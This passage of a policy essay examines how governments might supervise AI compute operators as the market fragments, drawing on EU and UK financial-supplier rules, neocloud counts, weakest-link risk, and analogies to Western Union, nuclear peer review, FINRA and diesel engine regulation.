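Europe has instead started from the customers of cloud companies. Banks and insurers run more and more of their work on a few clouds, so a failure at one cloud could disrupt many of these firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

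The supervisors can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. A company that won't cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months. The companies pay fees that cover the cost of overseeing them, whereas BIS has to seek funding from Congress every year. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, which gives supervisors a local company to deal with. If it doesn't, financial firms have to stop using it.

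Supervisors choose these companies by how many financial firms rely on them and how hard the companies would be to replace. Meta owns far more AI compute than most of the 19, but it sells no cloud services to banks and isn't on the list. Supervisors check whether services keep running and stay secure, and have no duty to find out who is training a large model.

Britain passed a similar law in 2023. The Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators supervise them under rules that took effect in January 2025. By the end of 2025, the Treasury had not designated any. Both laws show that a government can pick out a few operators and supervise them closely without waiting for the market to become concentrated, as long as it knows which operators matter to it.

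### The smaller operators

SemiAnalysis counted 124 companies renting out AI chips in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. The counts include the hyperscalers, but most of the companies are neoclouds. Part of the rise may come from a more thorough search. McKinsey estimated in 2025 that there were more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, with only about 10 to 15 operating at a meaningful scale in the United States.

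Few neoclouds own much AI compute. All operators other than the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese companies together hold about a sixth of the world's total. But neocloud revenue is growing fast. Synergy Research Group estimated it at over $5 billion for the second quarter of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and expected it to reach nearly $180 billion a year by 2030.

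Many people in the industry expect neoclouds to merge or fail. They borrow heavily to buy chips that lose value within a few years, they often depend on one or two customers, and they compete with companies that can design their own chips. But when CoreWeave agreed in 2025 to buy Core Scientific, which owns many of the data centers CoreWeave rents, for about $9 billion, Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down.

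Bankruptcies would not necessarily reduce the number of owners either. If a neocloud with 20,000 chips goes bankrupt, its lenders will sell the chips to whoever pays most. That could be one hyperscaler or forty small companies, and a regulator that wanted to know where the chips went would have to track the sale.

### Two hundred operators, or two thousand

The table shows what would change if equal-sized operators shared the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, allowing for chips running well below their top speed. The table assumes that each operator uses all its chips on the run and that adding chips doesn't reduce efficiency. The staffing figures use the earlier example's assumption of 2 examiners per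 operator plus 0.4 for each 1% of the world's compute.

| Equal operators | H100-equivalents each | Time for one operator to do the run alone | Operators needed to finish in 90 days | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 million | 1.4 days | 1 | 50 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 54 days | 1 | 440 |
| 333 | 60,000 | 90 days | 1 | 706 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 540 days | 6 | 4,040 |

With 200 operators, each could do the training run alone in 90 days, so a government that wanted to know about every such run would have to watch 200 companies instead of five. With 2,000 operators, none could do it alone in that time. As compute is split among more operators, the number able to do the run alone rises until there are about 333, then falls to zero.

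A moderately fragmented market is therefore the worst case for supervising large training runs. It has too many capable operators to examine closely, and each can do a large run without a partner who might report it. In a market of 2,000 operators, the regulator has far more companies to oversee, but it could concentrate on finding groups that work together.

The turning point depends on the size of the run and how many chips an operator can spare. A run of 10^27 operations would take about 600,000 H100s for 90 days, so with more than 33 equal operators, none could do it alone in that time. With 200, each would need 540 days. If other customers occupied half of their chips, each of the 200 operators would need 108 days for the smaller run.

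Both figures change over time. If the world's compute tripled, 1,000 equal operators could each do the 10^26-operation run alone. Developers also keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. A run that only a few companies could manage in 2023 may therefore be within reach of hundreds a few years later, and produce a more capable model than it would have in 2023.

The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI each have well over 60,000 H100-equivalents. The last sixth of the world's compute, about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, is enough for at most 55 more operators with 60,000 each. So between seven and about 60 operators outside China could do the run alone. The number is probably nearer the lower end, since much of the last sixth is in small holdings. Probably only six could do the run ten times larger: CoreWeave and the five hyperscalers.

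### One weak link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link problems in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with a low-lying circular island. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall at its end. The lowest stretch of wall determines whether the island floods, so a high wall doesn't protect a citizen whose neighbor builds a low one.

Some harms from compute need only one careless operator, however careful the others are. That operator might let a thief copy a dangerous model, or rent chips to a group planning a cyberattack. Suppose a government wants no more than a 5% chance each year that any operator commits such a lapse. If lapses are independent, each of five operators must keep its own chance below about 1 in 100. With 200 operators the limit is about 1 in 3,900, and with 2,000 it is about 1 in 39,000. A security team might manage 1 in 100, but nobody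 could measure whether an operator had achieved 1 in 39,000.

Running a stolen model also takes much less compute than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 25 of them could hold a 2-terabyte model with a trillion parameters. Four ordinary eight-chip servers could run it for a small group of people. Even if compute became as concentrated as is plausible, more than a few companies would still have four such servers.

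Whether covering the hyperscalers' 71% of compute is enough depends on the aim. A government can learn from five companies how fast AI compute is growing and what it is mostly used for. Covering those companies is also enough to raise the general level of security or slow the growth of total compute, because each extra percentage point of coverage adds about as much as the one before. If regulation halved security failures at the covered operators and did nothing elsewhere, and if failures were proportional to compute, total failures would fall by about 35%, a worthwhile reduction.

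Turning away a particular customer is different, because the customer can look for another operator. The remaining 29% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. A customer who wants 1,000 H100s needs less than 0.02% of that and will probably find them. A customer who wants 600,000 needs over a tenth of it, and few companies outside the five could provide that many at once. Regulating the hyperscalers therefore works fairly well against someone who wants to train the largest models in secret, but badly against someone running a stolen one.

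A government can raise coverage above 71% by adding the operators that matter for a particular harm. Adding CoreWeave and xAI, the two largest independent sources of frontier compute, brings the share to a little under 80%. The last sixth requires the most staff for each extra percentage point. If a single lax operator could enable the harm, the risk may also be greatest there, because customers turned away everywhere else will end up with those operators.

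### Training across several sites

The comparison between 200 and 2,000 operators assumes that small operators would find it hard to work together. They still would, but less so than before. The largest developers already train models across several data centers, which usually belong to one company or are connected by fast private links. Small groups have also trained models over ordinary internet connections, using computers with many different owners. Those models have been far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has publicly shown that the approach works at the frontier.

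If it did work, the 2,000 operators could form groups of six, and dividing the market further would no longer protect anyone. A group would still be easier to detect than a single company, because six firms would have to sign contracts, exchange data for months and handle billing, and an employee of any of them could report it. Regulators could also count the group as one operator. The US export rule defines linked data centers by how facilities connect and share work, so in principle the definition could cover sites with different owners.

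Volunteers who contribute their own machines would be harder to regulate, because they may sign no agreements and send no bills. For now, they have too little compute for this to matter to frontier training.

### Making someone else answer for small operators

A government facing hundreds of operators can license a few intermediaries and make the small operators work through them, rather than supervise every operator itself. Western Union, for example, transfers money through hundreds of thousands of shops and post offices around the world. Regulators can't examine every one, so they hold the company responsible for checking them.

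For compute, the intermediaries could be online marketplaces, several of which already rent out chips belonging to many small owners. A marketplace would check each customer once, so the owners would not need their own system. This depends on the marketplace checking customers properly. In 2017 Western Union forfeited $586 million and admitted that it had failed to discipline agents who helped swindlers collect money from their victims. The company had a reason to keep those agents because they brought in business. A government would have to examine the marketplaces as carefully as it examines large operators, and find a way to stop owners from renting out chips privately.

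Lenders could also help enforce export controls. Katten advises them to check data centers' export compliance before lending and to make a breach a default under the loan. A neocloud that owes $450 million on its chips might then have to repay it all at once if it rented to a prohibited customer. For a company with few assets of its own, that is a much bigger threat than a fine. But a lender that learned of a breach might keep quiet, since calling in the loan could bankrupt the company and leave the lender with used chips.

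Firms can also supervise each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and rate each plant, and the industry's insurer uses the ratings to set premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that one more serious accident would turn the public against them all.

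That motive was weaker in the chemical industry, whose Responsible Care program did not reduce pollution. Neoclouds probably resemble chemical companies more than nuclear utilities. A theft of customers' data from one neocloud might damage them all, since many buyers already doubt their security, but a missing identity check at one would hardly affect the others.

Most American stockbrokers that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises more than 3,000 firms, charges them fees, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. This lets the government deal with one organization instead of 3,000, but the arrangement has drawbacks. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on the board of its predecessor.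 FINRA can also cut off an expelled firm's business, and an association of compute operators would need a law behind it to do the same.

### The truck engine approach

The third option is to regulate whoever supplies the small firms. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, who also interviewed managers of chemical and electroplating companies, explain in *Compliance Costs, Regulation, and Environmental Performance* (2008) why American regulators did not try to clean up diesel trucking companies one by one. The industry has a huge number of small firms with thin profits, and new trucks are expensive. A rule that made all of them replace their trucks would have bankrupted many and angered the rest.

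The EPA instead limited emissions from new engines. Only a few manufacturers made heavy truck engines, and they had the engineers and the money to comply. From 2007, new engines could emit only a tenth as much soot as before. The EPA also made refiners remove nearly all the sulfur from diesel fuel, because sulfur would have ruined the new engines' soot filters. Truckers didn't need to know about either rule to end up with cleaner trucks.

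The approach did not require anyone to buy a new truck. Diesel engines last for decades, so the oldest and dirtiest trucks stayed on the road, often owned by the poorest companies. Many firms also bought extra trucks just before the 2007 standard to avoid the cost of the new engines. State governments offered money for replacements, and California eventually forced owners to retire old engines.

In 1998 seven of the manufacturers paid $83.4 million in penalties to settle government claims that they had sold more than a million engines with software that weakened pollution controls at highway speeds. The government could at least find the companies responsible and collect the money, which it could not have done with a million truckers.

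Old equipment would be less of an obstacle to regulating compute. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles in a year, at least half of it is less than a year old, so a requirement on new chips would soon cover most of what exists. A government could require chips to report their approximate location, as bills in Congress have proposed since 2025, or to stop running if their security software is outdated. Either rule would apply equally to operators with 50 chips and those with 5 million, and the small operators would have to do almost nothing.

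Customer checks fit this approach less well. A clean engine is clean whoever drives the truck, but the risk from a chip depends on who uses it, since it does the same calculations for a hospital as for a front company. BIS's new rule therefore can't solve the problem by requiring a better chip, and instead makes sellers ask data centers about their customers. This puts Nvidia in much the same position as Western Union, because it has to question companies whose orders it wants, including some it has helped to finance.

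Regulating suppliers also depends on there being few of them. An American trucker could not legally buy a new truck with an engine that the EPA had not certified. A data center owner in Malaysia who objects to the American rules may be able to buy Chinese AI chips instead, though for now these are less capable and Chinese manufacturers can't make enough even for customers at home. If that changes, the United States will lose much of its influence over small operators abroad, and the governments of the countries that host their data centers will have to supervise them directly.
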